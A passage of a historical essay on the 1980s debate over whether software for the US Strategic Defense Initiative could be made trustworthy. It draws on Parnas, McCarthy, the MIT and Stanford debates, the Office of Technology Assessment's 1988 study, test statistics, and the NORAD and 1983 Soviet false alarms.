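Parnas also thought that software became reliable only through corrections made in the field, and that what his typescript calls a "30 minute war" would leave no time for them. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to correct software, and in Vietnam, trucks that carried computers had debugging notes on their walls.

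The software would have to meet strict deadlines. Programmers often guarantee that a program will finish on time by planning for the heaviest possible load, but here the attacker would determine the load. Each sensor and weapon would also have its own large program, and different teams would keep modifying those programs for years after the defence was in place.

SDI shared most of these features with other systems. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer 2002), a guide to teaching the dispute, compared it with five of them. A telephone exchange has to respond at once but faces no intelligent enemy, and a chess program, which does face an opponent, can take its time. A fighter aircraft has to deal with both time pressure and an enemy, but engineers correct faults found over many flights. Of the six systems, only SDI had every complicating property on Bowyer's list in full.

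Parnas's argument depends mainly on the unpredictability of the attack and the lack of a realistic test. His point that programmers could not repair the software during an attack is weaker than he made it sound, because the satellites would have been in orbit for years before any war. They could have tracked ordinary rocket launches, and programmers could have corrected whatever faults appeared. But peacetime operation could not have exposed a fault that appears only when a thousand missiles are launched together.

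### Why he expected no rescue from better methods

According to Parnas, most programmers work by imagining what the computer will do, step by step. This method suits small programs but breaks down when many computers work at once, because there is no longer a single order of events to imagine. Even extensive testing may not find the resulting faults. Parnas cited a space shuttle flight that failed to start because of an unforeseen combination of sequences.

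Programmers therefore depend on finding and correcting errors, but the corrections can introduce new ones. Air Force captain Adams's 1990 thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, gives a range of 5 to 50 percent for the chance that a repair does so. At 50 percent, programmers would need an average of two repairs to remove each original error and any new errors introduced along the way.

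Parnas had spent years trying to improve these methods. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to build a second version of an existing military program, to show that the methods academics recommended would work on real military software. The Navy expected this to take two to four years, but the work was still going on in 1985. By then it had shown that engineers could write precise requirements and divide a military program into well-defined modules, but not yet that the finished code would be reliable and fast enough.

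Parnas concluded from this slow project that good design depends on experience with similar systems. That is a narrower claim than saying the methods would fail elsewhere, which one project could not prove. His team had found it unexpectedly hard, for instance, to isolate the part of the program that described the shape of the Earth, because nobody had done it before. No one had built anything like SDI either. "I am not a modest man," Parnas wrote, adding that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

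Parnas distinguished two meanings of artificial intelligence. The first was writing programs for tasks that had previously required human intelligence. He admired the best of this work, but thought it succeeded through careful study of each problem and offered no general technique that SDI could use. The second was building expert systems from specialists' rules of thumb, adding a new rule whenever the old ones failed. He called this approach dangerous because nobody could predict when such a program would fail. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

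Supporters also hoped for automatic programming, in which people would describe what they wanted and a computer would write the program. Parnas replied that each generation had used the phrase for whatever programming language came next. In a 1948 paper it meant a program that punched the right holes in paper tape when a programmer typed a short code. Better languages had reduced errors, but people also made mistakes in their descriptions. For SDI, nobody had the information needed to write a reliable one.

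The same difficulty limits mathematical proofs of correctness. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but if the specification describes the wrong decoys, the program will fail even though it has been proved correct. Parnas added that the mathematical description of a program was often harder to understand than the program itself, so people could easily make mistakes when checking it.

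### McCarthy and Jastrow

John McCarthy of Stanford University, a founder of artificial intelligence who had also developed some of the main methods for proving programs correct, disputed the claim that reliable SDI software was impossible. In a draft letter dated 31 July 1985, he charged that the scientists who made this claim were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the programme (McCarthy, 1985). In *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft from August, he wrote that no principle of computer science ruled out 10 million or 100 million lines of correct code.

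McCarthy was answering people who had made a stronger claim than Parnas's. The draft quotes Anthony Ralston, another computer scientist, who had told the journal *Science* that software problems doomed SDI and that there was no valid prospect of writing so many lines of code correctly. McCarthy was right that no theorem supports this claim. But Parnas asked how anyone could know that the code was correct, and the absence of a theorem does not answer that question.

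McCarthy replied that engineers could prove parts of the program correct and test the whole against simulated attacks more demanding than a real one. Such simulations could include more missiles than the Soviet Union owned, but they could not test the program against tricks their designers had not thought of.

In *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), written for an online forum on the dangers of computing, McCarthy said that he had sent his argument to three influential members of Congress at the suggestion of the physicist Robert Jastrow, one of SDI's main scientific defenders. McCarthy's notes *Computing for SDI* (1985) record that Jastrow also proposed the argument that engineers had already dealt with problems as long and as complex as this one.

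Their main example was AT&T's telephone software. McCarthy said in his letter that it had 50 million lines, compared with about 10 million expected for SDI, and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500, and that it had worked as soon as AT&T switched it on. In his notes three days earlier, he had described it as about as long as the SDI program. The discrepancy casts some doubt on the numbers, but even the lower figure would show that engineers had built a working program of the size expected for SDI.

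The comparison is good evidence against the claim that size alone makes software impossible, but weaker evidence against Parnas, who said that his argument did not depend on size. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) covered a Senate hearing in December 1985 at which Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, said that the telephone network was more reliable than its individual parts. Parnas replied that people used the network all the time and that no enemy was trying to make it fail.

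Correspondents on an online forum, the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), argued over the same example, the telephone system. Barry Shein of Boston University recalled a Bell engineer's stories of failures in the mid-1970s. Callers whose line went dead did not know that 25,000 other calls had dropped too, and by the time they redialled, a backup was running. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto answered that the worldwide telephone system was still far more complex than anything else people had built, though he did not claim that the experience would necessarily apply to SDI. Both could be right, because telephone engineers had mastered great complexity partly thanks to their customers' ability to call again.

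In December McCarthy drafted another *Statement on SDI* (1985), in which he argued that hardware had failed far more often than software in the space programme. If software proved a bigger problem in SDI, he reasoned, there was room to spend much more on it, since it had been a small part of the cost of most military programmes. He acknowledged that these were impressions from reading newspapers and proposed a survey of past projects to find what share of the failures, delays and extra costs had come from programming. In his notes for an *sdi debate* (1987), he observed that neither side seemed inclined to do such a study.

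Even a favourable survey would have left out an important difference between hardware and software failures. When a part wears out on one satellite, the same part on other satellites usually keeps working, so engineers can protect the system with spares. A programming error, however, is present in every copy of the software. Software could therefore fail much less often than hardware and still be more likely to leave the whole defence useless in battle.

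McCarthy and Parnas agreed that nobody yet knew what the software would have to do. McCarthy concluded that it was too early to call the task impossible, because SDIO had not even chosen its sensors and weapons. Parnas concluded that programmers would never have a specification they could rely on. McCarthy was right about the American system, since SDIO would eventually choose a design, but the programmers would still not know how the Soviet Union would attack.

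### The debates at MIT and Stanford

In October 1985 the two sides debated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whether SDI's computing requirements could be met. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, argued that this was impossible, while Danny Cohen, chair of the Eastport panel, and Charles Seitz, another panel member, argued that it was possible. The audience laughed when the moderator, Michael Dertouzos, said that planners wanted a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. Computers scattered through space can hardly keep identical records at every moment, especially under attack.

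Parnas said that by trust he meant people should be as confident in the defence as they are that their car will start when they turn the key. Weizenbaum argued that nobody can write software for a system whose specifications cannot be known in advance. Seitz replied with the Eastport group's case for a hierarchy of separate modules, a structure he said engineers already understood well.

Cohen answered points from Parnas's essays and, according to Bowyer's *Video Review*, suggested that the software's great size might even become an asset. He also cited the space shuttle's software as an example of a large, complex system that worked. Parnas pointed out that NASA can postpone a launch up to the last second, but the President cannot ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war.

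Bowyer thought that Parnas made the stronger technical argument. He summarised the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz answering "We can build it". This is a little unfair to Seitz, who quoted the panel's view that a good structure would also make the software easier to test. But Seitz had no way to test even a single battle group against an attack that no one could describe, so Bowyer's judgement seems right on that point.

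A second debate followed at Stanford on 19 December. Dave Caulkins, an opponent of SDI, described it in the Arms-Discussion Digest and warned that his account might be biased. Richard Lipton, a Princeton computer scientist who had been Parnas's student and sat on the panel, accepted many of Parnas's criticisms of the Fletcher panel's design. He proposed removing the overall battle manager and having each platform fight independently with software from a different supplier. He joked that the KGB could write one of the programs. Parnas replied that the platforms would still form a system, whatever Lipton called it.

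Lipton compared his design to the banking system, which works reasonably well although no one has ever tested it as a whole. Parnas told a story about a fraudulent cheque for $38,000 that bore one bank's name and another bank's magnetic code. The two banks' machines passed it back and forth until the money was gone. Lipton answered that the banking system had not collapsed.

That was a fair reply, because a defence could also survive many small errors. But the forger had exploited a rule that the banks shared, and an enemy might defeat many separately written programs at once in the same way. The banks could also correct the rule afterwards and carry on, which a country might not be able to do after its missile defence failed.

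Parnas's doubts were about what the programs would do after someone had ordered the defence to fire. At Stanford he said people would probably have enough time to make that decision themselves. Ashton Carter and other critics had expected that there would be too little time and that machines would have to decide.

### The organised opposition

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) sponsored the MIT debate. Computer scientists in California had founded the group a few years earlier out of concern about nuclear war, and SDI was a subject on which they could speak as experts. Jonathan Jacky, who reported on the debate for CPSR's newsletter, had already written about the software problem in *The Atlantic* in June 1985, shortly before Parnas resigned. Jacky says in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a later collection of his writings, that he believes this was the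 first article about the problem in a popular magazine.

Some members wanted the software to be more than trustworthy. In a 1985 letter to the Los Angeles Times, one who had helped to build the first computers wrote that the defence depended critically on "fully reliable" software and that developing it would take tens of thousands of person-years. Supporters could reply that no large system is fully reliable and that many work well enough.

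Greg Nelson and David Redell, two computer scientists associated with CPSR, analysed the Fletcher panel's plan for battle management and also doubted that anyone could make the software dependable without real use. Herbert Lin, a research fellow at MIT, reached a wide audience with his *Scientific American* article *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (Lin, 1985). According to its summary, developing reliable software for the defence "may be impossible", a more cautious view than Ralston's prediction of doom. Lin had told The New York Times that the basic lesson was that no program works the first time.

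In September 1986, the software for the Delta 180 experiment reportedly worked the first time, and SDI's supporters could cite it as a counterexample to Lin's rule. But success in one planned interception would not make first-time success likely for a far larger system facing an attack chosen by the enemy.

Cohen suspected that the critics had turned to software for convenience. He told the Senate that advances in sensors and other technologies had undercut their older arguments. This may explain why some of them turned to software, but it does not explain Parnas's criticism, since software had always been his field.

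In *Arguments That Count* (2013), the historian Rebecca Slayton offered another explanation for the prominence of computer scientists. She argued that physicists had gained influence over earlier missile-defence debates because they could support their judgements with established laws and calculations. Computer experts had warned about software since the 1960s, but their field was young and had few agreed principles. By the 1980s software engineering had become a discipline with its own literature and record of failed projects, so its members could present the difficulty of SDI's software as expert knowledge and not just personal opinion.

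McCarthy objected to this kind of authority. He thought his colleagues were presenting a political preference as a scientific finding. The charge has some force against those who called the task impossible in principle, but it is much weaker against Parnas, who gave his reasons at length and had experience with weapons software. McCarthy had a political preference too, and wrote in September 1985 that SDI should be built if possible.

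### The standard the software had to meet

McCarthy wrote in his July 1985 notes that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack. Buchsbaum told the Senate that critics were demanding perfection when a large system could compensate for errors. Both opponents of SDI and others had set that standard. *Science* reported in April 1985, in a passage quoted in the book chapter *Star Wars*, that the defence would need as many as 100 million lines of error-free code. It also quoted Edward Wegman, a mathematician at the Office of Naval Research, who worried that a few bad lines might set off a nuclear weapon.

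Parnas accepted that a program could contain thousands of small errors and still be trustworthy if experience showed that none of them did much harm. He feared a single serious error that nobody had found, and he told the Senate that decentralised designs could also fail catastrophically.

Adams attributed the disagreement between Parnas and Cohen to different readings of Reagan's speech. Parnas took the promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" literally, while Cohen regarded any progress towards an effective defence as a major accomplishment. The same software could therefore fail Parnas's standard but meet Cohen's.

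Suppose the defence has a 70 percent chance of working as planned and stopping half the warheads, and a 30 percent chance of failing completely. A Soviet planner who needs nearly all the warheads to arrive has only a 30 percent chance of success, which may well be enough to deter an attack. But an American President who wants to rely on the defence and give up retaliation faces a 30 percent chance of having no defence.

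Parnas's doubts still matter under the lower standard, because no one could establish that the figure was 70 percent and not 20. Supporters could reply that Soviet planners would not know the figure either, and that this uncertainty would deter them. That reply assumes the planners would know no more than the Americans. At MIT, Parnas mentioned Walker, an American with a security clearance who was found to be a long-time spy. Someone like him could give Moscow a copy of the program, and Soviet engineers might then find a fault that the Americans had missed.

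At Stanford, Parnas predicted that if the United States deployed a defence it could not trust, American leaders would act as if it were not there and keep their nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders, he thought, would have to assume that it worked, and their response would leave the United States worse off. His opponents also expected Moscow to take an unproven defence seriously, but they thought this would make Soviet leaders more cautious.

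Computer science offered no way to determine which response was likelier or how reliable a defence had to be. Cohen and Seitz, in *Star Wars Software*, a published reply to Lin and Parnas, wrote that the Eastport panel had dealt only with technical and management questions and had no mandate to propose national policy. The government had not settled how reliable the defence had to be either. Parnas took his standard from Reagan's speech, while his opponents preferred one closer to the Defense Department's reports, so each side could quote the administration in its support.

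## What tests and simulations could show

Parnas had said nobody could test the whole defence realistically before a war. His opponents agreed a full-scale test was impossible, but thought engineers could learn enough from smaller tests and simulations. The Eastport Study Group wrote that simulation could largely replace ordinary testing if engineers did it with "unprecedented thoroughness and finesse". Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the software, and OTA published its report in May 1988.

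### What engineers could test in peacetime

Engineers could test most of the parts separately. They could expose a processor to radiation, point a sensor at an ordinary rocket launch, or fire one interceptor at one target. OTA thought the 1984 Homing Overlay Experiment and later work had shown that a ground-launched interceptor could home in on an object in space, at least under favourable conditions.

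Tests with several targets were harder to arrange. To test the Army's Safeguard system, engineers installed a version at the Kwajalein missile range in the Pacific and fired one or two missiles at a time towards it. The Navy went further when it tested Aegis, its ship-defence system, on the cruiser *Ticonderoga*, firing 20 target missiles under simulated battle conditions. Some of the missiles flew together, so the trials covered fewer than 20 separate situations. The trials still revealed several software errors, which cost about $450,000 to fix.

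| Test | What it could show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| One component | Whether a sensor, processor or rocket meets its specification | How the parts affect one another |
| One interception | Whether a weapon can find and hit a known target | Choosing among many targets |
| A few satellites against a few missiles | Whether they can share tracks and divide the targets | The load after other satellites have failed |
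| The real software against a simulated attack | How the programs cope with thousands of objects and lost satellites | Anything the simulation's designers did not think of |

Small tests can fail to show how a system will behave under a heavy load. The Eastport group pointed out that an operating system may seem to work perfectly when a computer has little to do, then fail when heavier use causes an unexpected combination of delays. It also warned that new sensors do not always behave as their designers expect.

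No peacetime test could include a thousand Soviet missiles, the decoys the Soviet Union had kept secret, or an attack on the defence's own satellites. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also barred engineers from setting off nuclear explosions in space to test their effect on the sensors. Even small tests of anti-missile weapons in orbit raised questions about compliance with the ABM Treaty.

### How many successful trials it would take

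Suppose that engineers could somehow stage realistic battles, and that each battle had the same chance *p* of ending in total failure. The chance of *n* successes in a row would be (1 − p)^n. To rule out a given failure rate with 95 percent confidence, they would need a run of successes so long that a system with that failure rate would achieve it no more than 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

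Put the other way round, *n* trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a defence fails less than 1 percent of the time would take about 300 trials if none failed, and more than 470 if one did. That many trials would not be feasible with live targets. Three hundred trials with 20 target missiles each would use 6,000 missiles, more than four times the Soviet land-based force.

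The rule ignores what engineers know about the inner workings of a program they have written. OTA accepted that a simple design and a clear specification can sometimes support a convincing argument that a program does what it should. Such an argument could reduce the number of trials people would want to see, but OTA thought its strength was a matter of judgement.

Computers could easily run 300 simulated battles, but the calculation holds only if they are a fair sample of the battles the defence might have to fight. OTA's review described a measure of trust, suggested by Parnas, that was based on the same idea. Testers would pick inputs and internal states at random and calculate the chance that a catastrophic flaw remained, aiming for less than, say, 1 in 1,000. But to pick at random, they would have to know the full range of possible inputs, which for SDI included whatever the Soviet Union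 might do.

The program also has to stay the same, because a successful trial of last year's version is only indirect evidence about this year's. OTA noted that the Soviet Union would partly control how often the software changed, since programmers would have to respond to each new Soviet missile or countermeasure. The defence would have to pass its tests again after each change.

### The comparison with nuclear missiles

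SDIO replied that the United States already relied on weapons it had never tested as complete systems, including the Minuteman nuclear missile. OTA agreed that neither superpower had ever tested its nuclear force in war.

The Eastport group explained why people could still trust the US nuclear force. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about the same proportion in an attack, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's. The United States also had bombers and submarines, so a Soviet countermeasure against one weapon would not stop the others.

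Twenty tests give only a rough estimate of a missile's reliability. If 16 hit, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. But even at 56 percent, more than half of a large force would work if the missiles fail independently. The planners would be wrong about how well the force performed, but they could still retaliate.

The Eastport group wanted loosely coordinated battle groups partly so that engineers could judge a missile defence from tests of individual groups, as they judged the Minuteman force from tests of individual missiles. But shared software or an overload could still make the groups fail together. Minuteman missiles also share components and programs, but a Minuteman in flight does not have to handle thousands of targets that other missiles have missed.

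### The National Test Bed and continuous testing

SDIO planned to carry out much of its simulation at a facility called the National Test Bed. One long-term purpose of the facility was to simulate how the deployed defence's software would perform against a variety of attacks and under nuclear conditions. By June 1987, SDIO had spent or committed $13 million from the battle-management budget for the facility.

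OTA regrouped the figures and found that about $78 million, or 28 percent of that budget, was already going to battle simulations and the technology to run them. Fault tolerance, the ability to keep working after something fails, received $3.1 million, and new software engineering techniques received $2.5 million. OTA was concerned that SDIO was spending so little on these harder problems.

The Eastport group wanted several simulators, linked by a network, so that researchers could compare their results instead of relying on the National Test Bed alone. It feared that a single centre would have a monopoly and that secrecy would keep outsiders from using it, so its results would convince few people. Some simulators would model one sensor or weapon in great detail and run far slower than real time. Others would model whole battles roughly and run much faster, so that planners could try many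 strategies. A third kind would fall between these, running in real time and able to exchange data with real equipment.

That would allow what the group called "in-line" testing. Engineers would begin with a complete simulated defence and replace its parts with real ones as they became available. After deployment, they would keep testing by sending imaginary missile sightings to a battle group in orbit, letting its computers choose targets, and simulating the effects of its weapons. They could also introduce errors and remove satellites to see how the remaining ones performed, as NASA did with its "trouble-simulators".

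Continuous testing would be valuable for a defence that might wait decades for its first battle. It would use the actual satellites and their programs, and it could reveal ageing equipment and faults introduced by recent changes. But the weapons would have to stay in place, so a test could not include a real salvo. Engineers would also have to make sure the computers never confused a test with an attack.

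### When the enemy is a guess

Engineers usually check a simulation by comparing its predictions with what happens. The Eastport group called this "validation" and wanted at least one independent party to do it for every part of a simulation. Telephone companies can validate their simulations because they can count the calls that go through an exchange each hour. OTA found it difficult to see how anyone could gather equivalent data on a mass launch, a sky full of nuclear explosions, or the countermeasures the Soviet Union would choose.

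Comparing several simulators would help catch programming mistakes, but it would not reveal a mistaken belief about Soviet decoys if every simulator's designers shared it.

A simulated defeat can still be strong evidence of a flaw. If the defence fails against an attack that the Soviet Union could plausibly launch, the designers have a problem to solve, even if they aren't sure that the attack will come. They learn less from a success, which shows only that the defence works against attacks like the ones they have modelled. They can extend the tests to many kinds of attack. The Eastport group urged SDIO to spend heavily on "red teams" that would play the enemy and invent new attacks, though SDIO would not know which ones the teams had missed.

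A calculation with invented numbers shows why more runs would not solve this. Let *u* be the chance that the real attack falls outside everything in the simulator. The overall chance of failure is

(1 − u) × (failure rate for modelled attacks) + u × (failure rate for other attacks)

If thousands of runs have brought the failure rate against modelled attacks down to 0.1 percent, the remaining risk depends mostly on *u*, the chance that an attack is unforeseen, which no simulation can measure. If *u* is 20 percent and the defence would fail against half of the unforeseen attacks, the overall chance of failure is about 10 percent. Perfect performance in the simulator would barely change that figure, because nearly all the risk comes from attacks nobody has modelled.

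SDIO could have replaced some of the guesswork with measurements by building its own decoys and flying them past its own sensors to learn what a capable opponent might achieve. OTA reported that there was wide agreement that such experiments were needed, but that very little SDI money had gone into them.

### The study Congress ordered

The appropriations law for fiscal year 1986 called for a study of whether SDI was technically feasible and could survive an attack. The accompanying conference report also specifically asked for an analysis of whether SDI's software requirements could be met. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) delivered a classified version at the end of August 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Defense Department over what it could publish. The department withheld the last three chapters, on countermeasures and attacks on the satellites, although OTA and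 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization had agreed on a version they considered unclassified. OTA complained that this stifled "rational public debate". Readers could therefore see OTA's conclusions about how an enemy might respond but not the supporting analysis.

Guyford Stever of the National Academy of Engineering chaired the 18-member advisory panel for OTA's study. Its members included Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had argued against each other at MIT, the physicist Richard Garwin, and executives of defence companies. SDIO's chief scientist attended as an observer. OTA took sole responsibility for the conclusions and said that panel members did not necessarily endorse them, so the study does not show that Parnas and Seitz agreed.

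OTA also held a workshop on SDI's software in Washington on 8 January 1987. Larry Druffel, director of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, and the participants included developers of Safeguard, telephone switching systems and computer operating systems.

Nobody could directly measure how dependable an unwritten program would be, so OTA examined why people trust the large systems they already use. It identified seven reasons and judged that SDI would lack five of them: long use under difficult conditions, predictable surroundings, failures that do little harm, stable requirements, and designers who have built similar systems before. It could not judge the other two, simple design and disciplined development, until SDIO had a design. Of the five that SDI would lack, the telephone network had all, while Safeguard had only stable requirements and well-understood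 predecessors.

### The systems each side pointed to

Supporters and critics both argued from software that already existed. Here is how far each system resembled SDI:

| System | Size | Deadlines | Hostile action | Chances to find and repair faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone network | Probably at least as large, by supporters' estimates | Short, but delays do little harm | Fraud, seldom attempts at destruction | Millions of calls a day; engineers can reroute calls |
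| Space Shuttle | Smaller | Very short during flight | None | Several flights; NASA can postpone a launch |
| Aegis | About 2 million instructions, against some 8 million lines for SDI's first phase | Very short | Attack by aircraft and missiles | Trials at sea, then upgrades |
| Safeguard | Smaller, with one site to defend | Very short | Nuclear attack | Test firings, but no battle |

Buchsbaum of AT&T had also told the Senate that the telephone network already demonstrated most of what SDI's battle management needed. Designers and maintainers of the company's switching systems disagreed in a letter to Congress, which OTA quoted. They wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, even after rigorous tests. Their software had about one error per thousand lines when it went into service, and they said testing and simulation could not find those errors.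 At that rate, 8 million lines would enter service with about 8,000 errors. Most might be harmless, and Parnas himself considered error counts a distraction. But the letter was evidence against the idea that AT&T had learned to make such software work immediately. The company relied on being able to switch back to the old equipment while engineers repaired the new.

Both sides could cite the Space Shuttle. Four of its computers ran identical flight software and voted on critical calculations, while a fifth ran a different program as a backup. Twenty minutes before an early launch, the backup could not synchronise with the other four, and NASA had to postpone the flight. OTA pointed out that the failure came from the arrangement meant to protect against failures. Members of the Eastport group were more hopeful, writing in 1985 that the Shuttle had never had an error in the software critical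 to its ascent or descent, and that designers should separate dangerous errors from merely inconvenient ones. The Shuttle's record is good evidence that careful programmers can protect the most important parts of a large program, but its programmers knew the laws of motion it would obey and did not have to anticipate an enemy.

Aegis was designed to face an enemy, and SDIO cited it as a system that the Navy had put into service without testing it completely. But as of early 1988 it had worked only in trials and simulations, and OTA wrote that its success was "not yet fully determined". The military was clearly willing to rely on such software, but there was not yet enough evidence from Aegis to conclude that this was wise.

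Safeguard's task was the closest to SDI's. Its developers believed they could succeed because they were extending a long line of earlier systems. The line began with the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War, one of which eventually achieved a 90 percent success rate against German V-1 flying bombs. It continued through several generations of Nike missiles, each with only a few changes from the last. The final systems in the line were never used in combat, so nobody could confirm that they worked.

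Tests of Safeguard's prototype showed how much designers could learn before a war. The engineers found that they had prepared the software for the wrong set of faults. Because they had designed a general way of handling faults, they corrected the problem within a few weeks by changing perhaps 10 percent of the operational code. Supporters could reasonably credit good design and realistic testing for this. But experienced people had misjudged which faults would occur even in a system similar to earlier ones, and SDI's boost layer would have no close predecessors.

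OTA gave one example of large programs that regularly worked when needed. NASA used programs of 50,000 to 125,000 lines to calculate which way an unmanned spacecraft was facing. It had about 18 months to finish each one before launch, and its engineers were confident because they reused most of the previous program. Large programs could work the first time, but this depended on the kind of experience that SDI lacked.

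### A "significant probability" of catastrophic failure

OTA concluded that there would be "a significant probability (i.e., one large enough to take seriously)" of catastrophic failure the first, and presumably only, time the defence was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a fall of at least 90 percent in performance, such as stopping only 1,000 warheads when designed to stop 10,000. OTA admitted that this threshold was arbitrary. It did not put a number on the probability of failure, which was consistent with its view that people would have to judge the software's dependability subjectively, without any experience of battle.

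The review also raised the less-noticed possibility that the software might never pass even its peacetime tests. A large program under constant revision can reach a point where each change introduces more errors than it removes. OTA cited the software for one of the Navy's destroyers. A year into development, the Navy asked for active electronic warfare, then dropped the request a year later. On the maiden voyage, the captain reported that software faults kept the ship from performing its function. OTA thought the changes were a major cause, though probably not the only one. SDI's programmers could expect changing requirements for as long as the Soviet Union kept improving its missiles.

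The Soviet Union might also force the defence into use before engineers had finished testing it. OTA warned that Soviet weapons could attack the satellites while the United States was putting them into orbit, and that nuclear-armed rockets fired from the ground could severely weaken the first two phases.

SDIO officials answered that the software problems were manageable, that adequate testing was possible, and that SDI was no different in this respect from other advanced weapons. Some software developers took a middle position. They thought the government should try to build the system in stages, test it realistically at each stage, and abandon it if the tests did not show that it was trustworthy. OTA noted that this would mean keeping other options open in case the attempt failed, which could be expensive.

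OTA thought a government might still accept the risk of failure in a first-phase defence, because that phase would change the nuclear balance only slightly. A President and Congress might also decide to trust software that had passed every peacetime test, on the grounds that its main purpose was deterrence. If the Soviet Union never attacked, nobody would find out whether it worked. But OTA doubted that the United States would want to base a major change in its nuclear strategy on a defence it had little confidence in.

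### Whether the press misread OTA

Newspapers reported on the study on 24 and 25 April 1988, shortly before its publication. The Heritage Foundation replied in July with a paper on seven "myths" about SDI, the first of which was that limitations in computing and sensors would make the defence unworkable. The foundation complained that some reporters had taken a "significant probability" of failure to mean that the defence was likely to fail. It cited a joint letter to *The Washington Post* in which OTA director John Gibbons and SDIO director James Abrahamson had distinguished between the two.

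The complaint was fair on that point. OTA never wrote that failure was more likely than success. A 20 percent chance of the whole defence failing would be large enough to take seriously, but the defence would still be more likely to work than fail.

The Heritage Foundation then went much further, claiming that OTA had meant only a theoretical possibility, as a statistician might, and that the chances of failure were "remote". But OTA had explained in brackets that the probability was large enough to take seriously. The phrase the foundation quoted from the joint letter doesn't support its claim either, since a risk can be less than likely without being remote.

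The foundation also argued that it was unreasonable to hold SDI to a higher standard than other weapons, all of which carry some risk of failure. That is a fair argument about how much risk to accept, a decision OTA left to the President and Congress. The argument does not show that SDI's risk of failure was as small as that of other weapons.

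## False alarms and opposing defences

The software critics mostly feared that the defence would fail during a real attack, but SDI could also have opened fire when nobody had attacked. American and Soviet warning systems had already given false alarms. Officers had at least three minutes to find the error each time, while the commander of SDI's boost layer would have had about half a minute.

### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

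American warning satellites and radars reported to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). NORAD passed the results to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

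The missiles came from a tape of simulated attack data for testing the system. The computer scientist Borning (1987) explained in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that somebody had fed the tape into a NORAD computer that was connected to the live warning system through human error. Officers found that the satellites and radars had detected no launches, and the alert ended after six minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off from bases in the United States and Canada. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* still calls the data's route to the main warning centres inexplicable.

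Test data can easily be mistaken for a real attack because it is designed to resemble one. The Eastport group's plan for continuous tests in orbit would have exposed SDI to this risk for decades.

The next alarm was less convincing. At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones. About 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. The senior duty officers at the three centres conferred by telephone and doubted the warning, because the centres were receiving different information and the numbers followed no logical pattern. They cancelled the alert after 3 minutes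 and 12 seconds.

NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would recur, and it did three days later. According to a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), some SAC crews started their engines again, but officers contained the alarm before it led to another conference.

Engineers traced both June alarms to a failed chip in a computer that relayed NORAD's results to the other centres. To check the lines, the computer constantly sent messages in the same form as an attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zero. The messages lacked the standard checks that would have exposed the error. Congress's audit office, GAO (1985), testified that the chip cost 46 cents and that correcting the chip and the lax test procedures cost more than $16 million.

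GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Borning thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles, because people had time to judge the warning and the procedures called for confirmation from a second kind of sensor. Both can be right, since starting a bomber's engines is a reaction but is a long way from launching a missile. In 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect another false alert but thought that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

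### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one missile rising from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to begin with far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. By most accounts, roughly a quarter of an hour passed before the absence of missiles on Soviet radar confirmed that he was right. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket exhaust.

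Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that the KGB had made watching for preparations for a nuclear strike its main task in 1981, and that in 1983, the year of the alarm, a number of senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike.

Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, so neither side in the SDI debate could use it. Borning wrote in 1987 that he could not establish whether Soviet warning systems had failed in this way, but he had an American example of a natural event causing a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty after a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system.

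The 1983 alarm was the most relevant of these failures to SDI, because the boost layer would also have depended on infrared satellites to detect rocket exhaust. An SDI commander would also have had Petrov's main clue, the small number of missiles. But the false attack of 1979 had 1,400 missiles, about as many as the Soviet Union had in its whole land-based force.

### What a mistaken activation could do

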